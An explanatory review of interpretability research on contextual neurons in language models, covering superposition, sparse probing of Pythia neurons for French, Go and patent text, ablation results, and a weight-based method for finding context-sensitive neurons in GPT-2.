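# Do contextual neurons in language models encode one feature each, and how can mixed neurons be separated?

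## What is a contextual neuron, and what would make it monosemantic?

A contextual neuron is a unit in a language model that responds to the kind of text around a word, not only to the word itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that, on the word "return", activates only in Go code, even though many programming languages have a return keyword. Other neurons in the paper respond to French text or to US patent documents.

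A contextual neuron can respond to more than one kind of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. This neuron is as contextual as the Go neuron, since all four are kinds of text, but they have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to exactly one feature of the input, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Much of the difficulty in applying these terms is deciding what counts as one feature, which is easier once we know what a neuron computes.

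### What a neuron computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and after each token it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current work on contextual neurons studies transformers. In a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the model that contains the Go neuron), and the layers change this vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to a later token's stream. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, contain the neurons and process each token's vector separately.

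A neuron therefore has no direct access to the rest of the text. If it responds differently to "return" in Go and in Java, attention must already have brought evidence of the language from earlier tokens into the vector at "return". In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so first-layer neurons depend only on the current token, and contextual neurons can appear only from the second layer on.

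For each token, the neuron computes one number:

a = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the token's residual-stream vector after rescaling, w is the neuron's vector of input weights, and w·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a constant, the bias b, gives the pre-activation w·x + b, which the nonlinear function σ turns into the activation a. A common choice for σ is GELU, which brings strongly negative values close to zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so the activation stays near zero until w·x is high enough.

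The neuron also has a vector of output weights, w_out, and it adds a·w_out to the residual stream. Since w_out is fixed after training, only a changes from token to token. If a neuron activates on both Korean text and citations, its outputs in the two cases can therefore differ only in strength. Any later computation that depends on distinguishing Korean text from citations must use other information in the residual stream.

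The Go neuron belongs to Pythia, a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Gurnee and colleagues used seven of these models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. EleutherAI trained Pythia on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset that includes GitHub code, Wikipedia, patents, court documents, emails and European Parliament proceedings. Each text in The Pile comes with its source, which gives researchers ready-made labels for many contexts. Other experiments on single neurons use GPT-2, an older family of models that OpenAI released in 2019.

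### Why a single neuron might mean something

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively favours defining a feature as, roughly, a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. On that definition, a mixed neuron in a small model may combine features that a larger model would represent with separate neurons. In looser everyday use, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French".

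Much of the theory also assumes that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, so that a vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. These directions need not align with individual neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest example, which starts with two neurons that carry one feature each. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. The neurons look polysemantic only because of the axes chosen for examining the activations.

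The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with identical outputs. MLP neurons are different because σ acts on each of them separately, so a rotation just before σ changes the function the model computes. The neurons therefore form what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. There is some reason for a network's features to line up with these axes, because two features on separate neurons can each pass through σ without disturbing the other. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking what a neuron means, but not as a guarantee that it means anything.

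The argument from symmetry does not fully hold in practice. Researchers have found that the coordinates of the residual stream do have special significance, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. For MLP neurons, there is some direct evidence that individual neurons are meaningful units. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect two-word phrases such as "social security" from one neuron at a time, then repeated this with five random sets of neuron combinations. The best single neurons predicted the phrases better than the best random combinations, but the experiment did not test contexts.

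### Why neurons share features

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. It is hard to check directly whether models do this, since nobody has a list of their features. Gurnee and colleagues argue from examples instead. They point out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and has probably stored something about more people than that.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how it works. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. To read f₁ back, we take h if it is positive and 0 if not; to read f₂, we do the same with −h. Both readings are correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and both readings are wrong.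 This happens with probability p². The method recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 for p = 0.01 but only 0.57 for p = 0.3. A purely linear reading never recovers more than half. One dimension can therefore store two features with little error if they are rare and the reading is nonlinear. The error that one feature causes in the reading of another is called interference.

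Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. When the features were always present, the network kept only as many as it had dimensions and dropped the least important. As the features became rarer, the network began to represent extra ones, starting with the less important features and at first in opposed pairs like f₁ and f₂ above. The most important features were the last to share a dimension. These are toy networks, and it is unsettled how far the account applies to real language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the theory useful but says it "still isn't that tested".

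Neurons can also be shared when there are enough for every feature. The 45-degree rotation is one way this happens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, points to work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which a network overlaps distinct features even though it has enough neurons for all of them. Bricken and colleagues give another reason, which is particularly relevant to contexts. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict perfectly on A but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training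 therefore favours the mixed neuron. Korean text and HTTP requests seem similar to A and B, since they rarely occur together and tend to be followed by different tokens. Bricken and colleagues reached this explanation after they trained models in a way that ruled out superposition and still got polysemantic neurons.

### Why a context might get a neuron of its own

Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless proposed that context features are good candidates for monosemantic neurons, partly because these features are important. Whether a text is French affects the prediction of nearly every token in it, so a clean signal for French may be useful often enough to justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

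Contexts and two-word phrases also differ in how their features interfere. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two phrase features are never present together, and the case in the example above where both are on and both are misread never comes up. Contexts can occur together, since a patent can be in French. They are also rarely all-or-nothing for the model, which has to infer that a text is French from many small pieces of evidence. The result behaves more like a sliding scale than a switch, so a little interference from another feature is hard to tell from weak but real evidence of French.

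However, many contexts exclude one another, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. They imagine 100 neurons that each encode one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. No passage is both, and the residual stream could already hold the information about which it is, so later layers could tell which feature each activation represents. Gurnee and colleagues add that even an important, common feature probably has rare features that seldom occur alongside it, and could share a neuron with those. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for contexts that overlap, and much less so for pairs like Go code and French prose. It gives a reason to look for monosemantic neurons among those that encode contexts, but not enough reason to believe that any particular one is monosemantic.

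*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consensus in the field as a move from interpreting single neurons to interpreting directions that span many neurons. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, turned 512 neurons into 4,096 directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) departs from this consensus, and one of the neurons it lists for a language task has the description "French connectors or conjunctions".

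### Three things "one feature" can mean

Most commonly, a neuron is said to encode "one feature" if it activates on one kind of input text. This leaves open what counts as one kind. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, but they admit that the distinction is subjective. A neuron that responds to French and Italian could be classified either way. A neuron may also track a single property for which the observer has no word. A comment under the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone studying a detector that, unknown to them, measures entropy. Its reading rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so they conclude that it must be polysemantic.

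"One feature" can also refer to the effect on the output: whenever the neuron activates, it changes the model's predictions in one consistent way. Every neuron is consistent in the trivial sense that its w_out never changes. But later layers may use that vector differently depending on what else is in the stream, as in the case of Python and romance novels, so the effect on predictions can still vary. Bricken and colleagues say that for a good feature, we should be able to describe both when it is active and what changing it does downstream, and the two descriptions should agree. A neuron that tracks French perfectly could still fail this standard if the rest of the model doesn't use its output.

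In the remaining sense, a neuron is monosemantic if a single computation in the earlier layers drives it. Two neurons could activate on the same texts, one because of a single "this is French" signal in the residual stream and the other because several unrelated signals each push it over its threshold. The clearest demonstrations come from vision models. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) shows a neuron that responds to both mazes and hairy dogs, with a separate circuit behind each response, and splits it into two "virtual" neurons, one for each circuit. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) divide a neuron's incoming weights among several sub-units whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's activation. Such parts, each meant to track one feature within a neuron's activation, are called sub-latents.

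A neuron can be monosemantic in one of these senses and not in another, so it is easy to read too much into an experiment that tests only one. Three questions about contextual neurons remain open. The first is whether those that look clean each encode a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues thought theirs appeared genuinely monosemantic, but called this extremely difficult to prove, because a sufficiently rare second feature may never appear in a sample of text. The second is how to find and separate the unrelated contexts behind a plainly mixed neuron. The third is whether the same contextual neurons reappear when someone retrains the model on the same data with a different seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. If the neuron that mixes Korean and citations were replaced by one with a different mixture in the second run, that would suggest the pairing owed more to chance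 than to anything the two share.

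## How are contextual neurons found with labelled text, and how specific are they?

The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 131,072 neurons, too many to inspect one by one. One way to find a French neuron among them is to take texts already labelled "French" and look for the neurons that best predict the label. Gurnee and colleagues call their version of this method sparse probing. They train a simple classifier to recognise a context from the activations of at most k neurons, so with k = 1 the classifier picks out a single neuron.

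### Sparse probing, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues began with labelled texts. For natural languages, they used 28,084 passages in nine languages from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. For programming languages, they used 5,397 passages of GitHub code in nine languages, labelled by language-recognition software, and kept only the files that it classified with more than 90% confidence. They labelled a further 8,413 passages by their source within The Pile. All these passages were up to 512 tokens long. Each label became a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage is in French. Together with grammatical, factual and other features, this made over 100 questions in ten categories, and they trained probes for them on all seven Pythia models.

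The "no" examples matter as much as the "yes" examples. A probe meant to find a neuron for politicians may instead find one for anything political if the "no" examples are all names of other people, or one for people in general if they are random tokens. The Europarl data has a similar weakness, because every passage is about parliamentary business. A neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would score as well on this data as one that responds to all French.

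Next, the activations must be reduced to one number per neuron for each passage. Gurnee and colleagues took the average over the passage's T tokens:

ā_j = (a_j1 + a_j2 + … + a_jT) / T

Here a_jt is the activation of neuron j on token t. For code, they left out the first 50 tokens, which are often licence text. Averaging hides which tokens activate a neuron, so a neuron that activates only on French nouns also has a higher average on French passages than on others. They therefore later recorded the best neurons' activations on every token.

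The third step is to choose the neurons. A layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which form about 33.5 million possible pairs, so trying every combination becomes impractical as k grows. The simplest shortcut is to score each neuron by how much higher its average is on French passages than on the rest, and keep the k neurons with the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with more elaborate methods, including one that can provably find the best subset when k is small. For k = 1, the average F1 score (defined below) was 0.832 with the simple method, 0.831 with the provable one and 0.573 with randomly chosen neurons. The simple method took about 0.3 seconds and the provable one 53 seconds. These figures are averages over all models and features, not only contexts.

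The fourth step fits a logistic classifier to the chosen neurons, which estimates the probability that a passage is French:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ā₁ + … + β_kā_k))

Fitting adjusts the coefficients β so that p is high for French passages and low for the others. Gurnee and colleagues weighted the two classes equally because only about one passage in nine was French. With k = 1, the classifier labels a passage French if the neuron's average activation falls on one side of a cut-off.

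Finally, they scored the classifier on passages they had not used to fit it, so memorising the training passages could not raise its score. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of such methods, point out that a probe may still learn the task by itself and not reflect anything the model has learned. This is much less likely with a cut-off on one neuron than with a probe that has thousands of inputs. Sajjad and colleagues also note that probing can find neurons only for concepts that somebody has labelled.

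### Precision, recall and F1

The scores come from three counts. True positives (TP) are French passages that the classifier labels French, false positives (FP) are other passages that it labels French, and false negatives (FN) are French passages that it misses. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of passages labelled French that really are French
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of French passages that the classifier finds
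- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but two neurons with the same F1 can respond to very different text. Suppose a test set has 100 passages in each of nine languages. If a neuron responds equally to French and Italian, the classifier labels all 200 of those passages French, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A neuron that responds to only half of the French passages and to nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and the same F1.

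High recall with low precision suggests the neuron responds to something broader than the label. It may also mean the neuron is polysemantic. If the label is French, for example, a neuron for French and Korean would give the same pattern as one for French and Italian. Gurnee and colleagues found that all their neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision, and these neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. High precision with low recall suggests the neuron responds to something narrower than the label.

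Two neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter model show both patterns. One, found in a search for passive verbs, activates on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. The other, found in a search for verbs of any kind, activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. It would be a mistake to name either neuron after the label used to find it.

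Precision also depends on how common the context is in the test data. Suppose a neuron responds to every French passage but also to 1% of the others. If 100 of 900 test passages are French, its precision is 0.93. If only one passage in a thousand were French, its precision would be 0.09. So a high score on a test set is a good reason to look at a neuron more closely, but it doesn't prove that the neuron has a single meaning.

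### The French, Go and patent neurons

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the activations of the best neurons for each context on individual tokens inside and outside that context. The French, Go and patent neurons activate almost only inside their contexts. Because this comparison uses every token's activation rather than an average, it can also distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, which would be inactive on most French tokens.

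However, Go code and French prose contain different words, so a neuron could separate them by detecting a few frequent words. The second comparison therefore holds the token fixed. For each token, Gurnee and colleagues compared the neuron's average activation in different contexts and looked for the largest differences. The "return" example comes from this comparison, for the Go neuron 1B.L6.N3108 (neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model). Such differences are the most convincing evidence that these neurons are contextual.

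The third kind of evidence comes from ablation. Gurnee and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at zero on every token and measured how much the model's loss rose. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Removing a contextual neuron made predictions clearly worse in its own context and barely changed them in other contexts. The small effect in other contexts is less informative than it looks, because zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero on English text changes little there. The rise in loss within the neuron's own context shows that the rest of the model uses the neuron's output, which a good probing score doesn't guarantee. For example, the same probes found neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, but ablating them one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people.

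The size of the effect varied greatly. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. If the loss on a passage were 3, this would raise it to 3.24 and lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, which could mean that each contextual neuron matters less when more neurons share its function. But the two figures may also come from different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues don't name the context for the 0.2% figure, and their other examples from this model are neurons for sources of text, not for languages.

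*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) provides some independent support for an effect of model size. In its experiment, which increased the activations of language-specific neurons instead of removing them, perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rose more in smaller models. The paper suggests that smaller models may concentrate language identity in fewer neurons.

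Besides these three neurons, an appendix gives 21 more, for natural languages in the 70-million-parameter model, programming languages in the 1-billion-parameter model and sources of text in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues selected these as clean examples, so they show that many contexts have such neurons, but not that every context does. Because each group comes from a different model, we can't use them to follow one kind of neuron from small models to large ones.

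Even the clean neurons don't match their labels exactly. Many of the code neurons are inactive on comments in code files. The French neuron activates on French names and other words closely associated with France in text in other languages. These exceptions barely change averages over whole passages, because a passage of 512 English tokens may contain only a few French names, and a Go file with some comments still has plenty of other code. Gurnee and colleagues treat the exceptions as confirming each neuron's main role, which is reasonable, since a comment is mostly ordinary prose and a French name is weak evidence that French text will follow. But the exceptions also mean that "is in French" only approximately describes what the neuron responds to.

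### What changes as models grow

To study the effect of model size, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1, and compared each model's best layer. Larger models needed fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. Size made little difference for parts of speech and two-word phrases. When the probes used few neurons, the smallest models did best on some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation.

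Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes with opposite effects. The first is based on the quantization model of scaling from earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, in which models learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger models learn more of them. A feature that was too unimportant for a small model to learn can then gain a dedicated neuron in a larger one. Gurnee and colleagues found that some contexts, though not all, have a single good neuron only in sufficiently large models.

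The opposing process is neuron splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and people shouting on the internet. If capitals had four equally common uses, each with its own neuron, a probe for capitals with k = 1 would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4. The score would fall even though the neurons had become more specific. A French neuron could split in the same way, into one for French legal text and one for French conversation, and a probe for French would then score lower on the larger model.

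A low score at k = 1 followed by a high score at k = 4 is difficult to interpret. It could come from splitting, or from superposition, where several polysemantic neurons jointly represent the feature. Checking whether the neurons activate together can often distinguish the two. In superposition, several neurons activate on the same input. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, and only one of them activates for each athlete, as we would expect from splitting. But this check fails for features that are combinations of others. A model could represent "living female footballer" with three separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, and all three would activate together without any of them being polysemantic.

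Gurnee and colleagues proposed a more direct test of splitting, which is to predict a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. They left this for future work, so their account of splitting remains an interpretation of how the scores change. The Pythia models are well suited to the test because they were all trained on the same data in the same order.

### Later work on larger models

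These findings all date from 2023 and come from one family of models. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic conclusions to apply to models like GPT-4, although their largest model was more than ten times smaller than the leading models of the time. A supervisor of the work later commented under their forum post that the results had largely "stood the test of time". Newer studies partly support the findings, but they tend to test either single neurons or whole-text contexts, not both together.

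Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) repeat the probing method most closely in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They used sparse probes to compare ordinary "dense" models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They tested six models of each kind, including Pythia 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 58 concepts. In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe using one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe using 64, while single-neuron probes did much worse in the dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

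This comparison calls for caution. Herbst and colleagues scored each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also picked the best result from all layers and experts, and the mixture-of-experts models can have more neurons to pick from. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 1,050,000, against 352,000 in the dense OLMo-7B. A more basic limitation for contextual neurons is that the 58 concepts are all properties of individual tokens, such as being a noun or part of a function call, and none is a property of a whole text, such as being written in French or Go.

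Herbst and colleagues found that one expert in OLMoE is something like a contextual unit. It is active mostly in legal and patent documents, and makes words like "patents" and "inventor" more likely. If its neurons' activations were counted as zero whenever the expert was inactive, all of them would look specific to such documents, regardless of what each neuron responds to. Anyone looking for a patent neuron in a mixture-of-experts model would therefore need to separate the neuron's own selectivity from the router's.

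Two other results from 2026, neither about languages or kinds of document, suggest that single neurons are still worth studying in newer models. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* also found that mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones at k = 1, for features related to personalising answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test.

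The studies that do test such contexts mostly remove whole groups of neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that zeroing the neurons specific to a language or culture mainly raised perplexity on that language or culture, while zeroing randomly selected neurons had a negligible effect. This matches the pattern in Pythia and adds a control. But a group can be specific even if its individual neurons are not, because their other meanings may be spread over so many contexts that removing the group has little effect on any one of them.

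Programming languages have given weaker results. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a search for neurons specific to 11 programming languages. It used LAPE, which selects neurons whose activations are concentrated in few languages. For some languages, removing the selected neurons did no more damage to that language than to others. Languages such as C# and Java, which resemble several others, were especially hard to separate, and in CodeLlama 7B the changes in perplexity were not significant. The models and selection method differed from those used to find the Go neuron, so these results don't contradict that finding, but they are a reason not to assume that every programming language has such a neuron.

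Results on Hindi suggest that a "language" neuron may also track the writing system rather than the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares neurons linked to Hindi in its native script with neurons linked to Hindi in Latin letters. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the neurons that appeared only for the native script had a large effect on Hindi text (a perplexity ratio of 7.74), while ablating the neurons common to both scripts had modest effects. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the French neuron, because eight of the nine Europarl languages use the Latin alphabet, so script alone could not distinguish French from Spanish or Dutch. The ninth language is Greek, and the same probe could not distinguish a neuron that detects Greek from one that detects only Greek letters.

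## Can contextual neurons be found from a model's weights?

Sparse probing depends on labelled texts. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, instead calculated, mostly from the weights, how strongly each token in a model's vocabulary pushes a neuron towards or away from activating. The calculation covers all 50,257 tokens for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons. In GPT-2, unlike in Pythia, each layer's MLP runs after its attention, so even first-layer neurons can respond to earlier tokens.

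The weights are nearly enough to find contextual neurons, but the calculation also needs one number for each of six attention heads. Gibson measured these numbers on a single text.

### Splitting attention into position and content

For the token at position n, an attention head compares a vector computed from that token, the query, with a vector for each token up to n, the key. Each comparison gives a score sᵢ. The head then gives token i the weight

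weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

This formula, the softmax, makes the weights sum to 1. The head multiplies a third vector for each token by that token's weight, sums the results, and adds the total to the residual stream at position n.

In the first layer of GPT-2, a token's vector is the sum of one embedding for the token itself and another for its position. The score is therefore roughly a position part plus a content part, and exponentiating turns this sum into a product:

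weightᵢ = posᵢ · f(xᵢ) / D, where D = pos₁ · f(x₁) + … + posₙ · f(xₙ)

Here f(xᵢ) depends on the token at position i, while posᵢ depends only on the position. Gibson scales the posᵢ to sum to 1, so they are the weights the head would give if all the tokens were identical. Gibson calls these weights the head's positional kernel.

The split isn't exact, because GPT-2 rescales each vector by its length before attention, and the length depends on both embeddings. The two embeddings are nearly at right angles, so the length is easy to estimate. In a test on 100 web texts, using the separated version typically moved only about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

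### Why one calibration text is enough

D makes this difficult because it depends on every token so far. Changing one word therefore changes the weights of all the others. If D were constant, each word would have a fixed effect regardless of its neighbours.

D is a weighted average of f over the text, and averages over many tokens vary less than averages over few. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of D would be

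Var(D) = (pos₁² + … + posₙ²) · Var(f)

If a head spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, the sum of squares is 1/m. The standard deviation of D is then about a seventh of f's when m = 50 and nearly half when m = 5. So D is most stable when the head attends broadly and f differs little between tokens.

Six of the 12 heads fit this description reasonably well. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, an earlier forum post on the same heads, reports that their kernels decay over about 50 tokens. Of the other six, three attend mainly to the last five tokens, two attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token, and one has no clear role.

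Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured D directly, with "the" as the current token. D was moderately stable within a text. Across 1,000 web texts, it clustered around a common value, though more tightly for some heads than for others. The three least stable heads respond differently to stop words (common words like "the" and "of"), and the share of stop words varies between texts. Program code, for instance, gave outlying values for two of these heads. It is therefore safer to treat D as constant within one kind of text than across all text.

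Gibson chose a "calibration text" with an average share of stop words and recorded D for each of the six heads, with "the" in the middle of the model's context window. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a companion post, explains that some step like this is unavoidable, since D depends on the surrounding text and can't be determined from the weights alone.

### From attention to word scores

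With D fixed, we can follow a single word from the heads to a neuron. Suppose head h would add the vector v_h(t) to the residual stream if it gave word t its full attention. A neuron with input weights w receives w·v_h(t), divided by s, the rescaling before the MLP. The six kernels are similar, so Gibson replaces them with one median kernel. The heads' joint contribution to the neuron's pre-activation is then approximately

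pos₁ · c(x₁) + … + posₙ · c(xₙ)

where c(t) is the sum, over the six heads, of f_h(t) · (w·v_h(t)) / (D_h · s).

The number c(t) is the word's contribution score for this neuron. The scores don't change from text to text, so the neuron's input from these heads is a weighted average of the preceding words' scores. The order of the words matters only because nearer words get more weight.

Gibson calculated the scores for all 3,072 neurons and kept those whose 20th-largest score exceeded 5.0. This threshold requires at least 20 words to have a strong effect, as we would expect if the neuron responds to a context. The paper's appendix lists about 150 neurons, with topics such as astronomy, cryptocurrency, American football and legal statutes. It omits neurons whose top words were mostly meaningless fragments and others that reflected offensive stereotypes, so we can't use the list to estimate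 what share of contextual neurons have a clean meaning. All the experiments together took under ten minutes on one GPU.

To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at each position of a text in turn, ran the real model, and calculated what the six heads contributed to each neuron. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the real and approximate contributions was 0.9485. The approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained.

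Some of the error is systematic. For one neuron that activates on religious texts, the approximation consistently underestimates the heads' contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words. The earlier post tested a similar approximation of the whole neuron and found noise of about ±0.5 at individual tokens, but the approximation tended to agree with the model on whether a neuron activates. This is good enough for working out roughly which contexts a neuron responds to. But the correlation of 0.9485 is only for the six heads, and doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activation comes from them.

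### The Commonwealth English neuron

Gibson's main example is neuron 704, which activates on Commonwealth English. Its highest-scoring words include "UK", "London", "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "NHS", and its lowest-scoring ones include "favor", "color", "center", "Texas" and "GOP". The neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from its activations there.

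The low scores are as important as the high ones. *Positional kernels of attention heads* compares the neuron to Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up. The neuron responds to the total evidence for Commonwealth English, which "colour" raises and "color" lowers.

It is less clear what the one feature would be. Gibson describes the neuron as distinguishing two varieties of English. DeepSeek R1, the language model Gibson used to label the neurons, called it "UK Culture and Governance". The scores fit both descriptions, but some texts match only one of them. An American newspaper's report on a London election has British names but American spellings, while an Australian recipe may have "flavour" but no British names. Measuring the neuron's activation on such texts would show how much each kind of evidence matters. Even if either kind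 were enough to activate it, the two usually occur together and both suggest a British or Commonwealth source, so calling the neuron polysemantic would be an exaggeration.

Neuron 300 also detects British text, but its output points in the opposite direction to neuron 704's. The earlier post suggests that the two may partly cancel to keep their total output from getting too large. If so, they have opposite effects on the rest of the model, even though the descriptions of their inputs are nearly the same. The word scores don't show this difference because they concern only the input side.

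### When the high-scoring words fall into two groups

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2* raises three open questions that Gibson doesn't discuss: whether these neurons are monosemantic, how one might divide them into sub-latents, and whether they recur in retrained models. It describes some of the neurons as seemingly monosemantic and others as hard to understand, and says there is no general reason for the directions these heads construct to line up with single neurons.

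Word scores have an advantage over text samples for testing whether a neuron is monosemantic, because a word associated with a second feature gets a score even if that feature is too rare to appear in a sample. Gibson makes the related point that the results are less likely to be artefacts of a particular dataset.

Some of the published word lists look mixed. DeepSeek R1 labelled neuron 1292 "Health and Nutrition" and classed it as coherent. Its top words include "protein", "eggs" and "cholesterol", but also "income", "earnings", "apartments", "rivers" and "Mountains". Gibson had prompted the model to give one topic per neuron and to list a few out-of-place words as "leniencies", so a single label is weak evidence of a single feature. Other lists are ambiguous. The list for neuron 1977 combines education with sport, which could be two features or one feature for American college life.

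An invented example shows what it would take to separate such a neuron, which Gibson doesn't attempt. Suppose a neuron has these scores:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| protein | 6 |
| eggs | 5 |
| vitamin | 5 |
| income | 6 |
| salary | 5 |
| tax | 5 |
| all other words | 0 |

Suppose also that the heads spread their attention evenly over the last ten tokens, and the neuron activates when the average score exceeds 1.5. A passage containing "protein", "eggs" and "vitamin" once each averages (6 + 5 + 5) / 10 = 1.6, so the neuron activates. A passage containing "income", "salary" and "tax" also averages 1.6 and activates the neuron.

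The scores alone don't reveal the two groups, since "protein" and "income" both have a score of 6. We see two groups because we know which words belong together. An automatic method would need another way to group the words, such as by how often they appear in the same texts or how similar their embeddings are.

Once we have the groups, the heads' contribution is easy to divide because it is a sum. One part comes from the food words and another from the money words, and these parts are natural candidates for sub-latents. The activation is harder to divide. In a passage with "protein", "eggs" and "income", the food words contribute 1.1 and the money words 0.6. The total of 1.7 activates the neuron, but neither part would be enough alone, so there is no obvious way to assign the activation to one feature or the other.

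The earlier post suggests that singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, might separate the sub-latents. But SVD can't separate one neuron's scores, because a single column of numbers contains only one such pattern. One could instead give each of the six heads its own column, since the total score combines their contributions. This would produce at most six patterns, and it is an open question whether they would match different contexts. A different approach groups a neuron's inputs by what earlier parts of the model contribute to it.

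Features can also combine by subtraction, which is harder to spot in a list. The top words of neuron 1621 include years from both world wars and "Sherman", a general in the American Civil War. The post's interpretation is that the neuron's scores represent a "war" feature minus a "21st century" feature, which would make the top and bottom words misleading. A word associated with recent wars would get a positive contribution from one feature and a negative one from the other, so it could score near zero and appear in neither group.

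### What the word scores leave out

Fixing the current token is probably the most important simplification. A head's query depends on the current token, so the scores calculated for "the" may not apply when the current token is "return". According to the earlier post, this should be the main source of error if its approximations of the other heads and of the rescaling hold. A neuron that responds to a word only in a particular context might look unremarkable in the list for "the". One could calculate a separate list for each current token, but then each neuron would have 50,257 lists instead of one.

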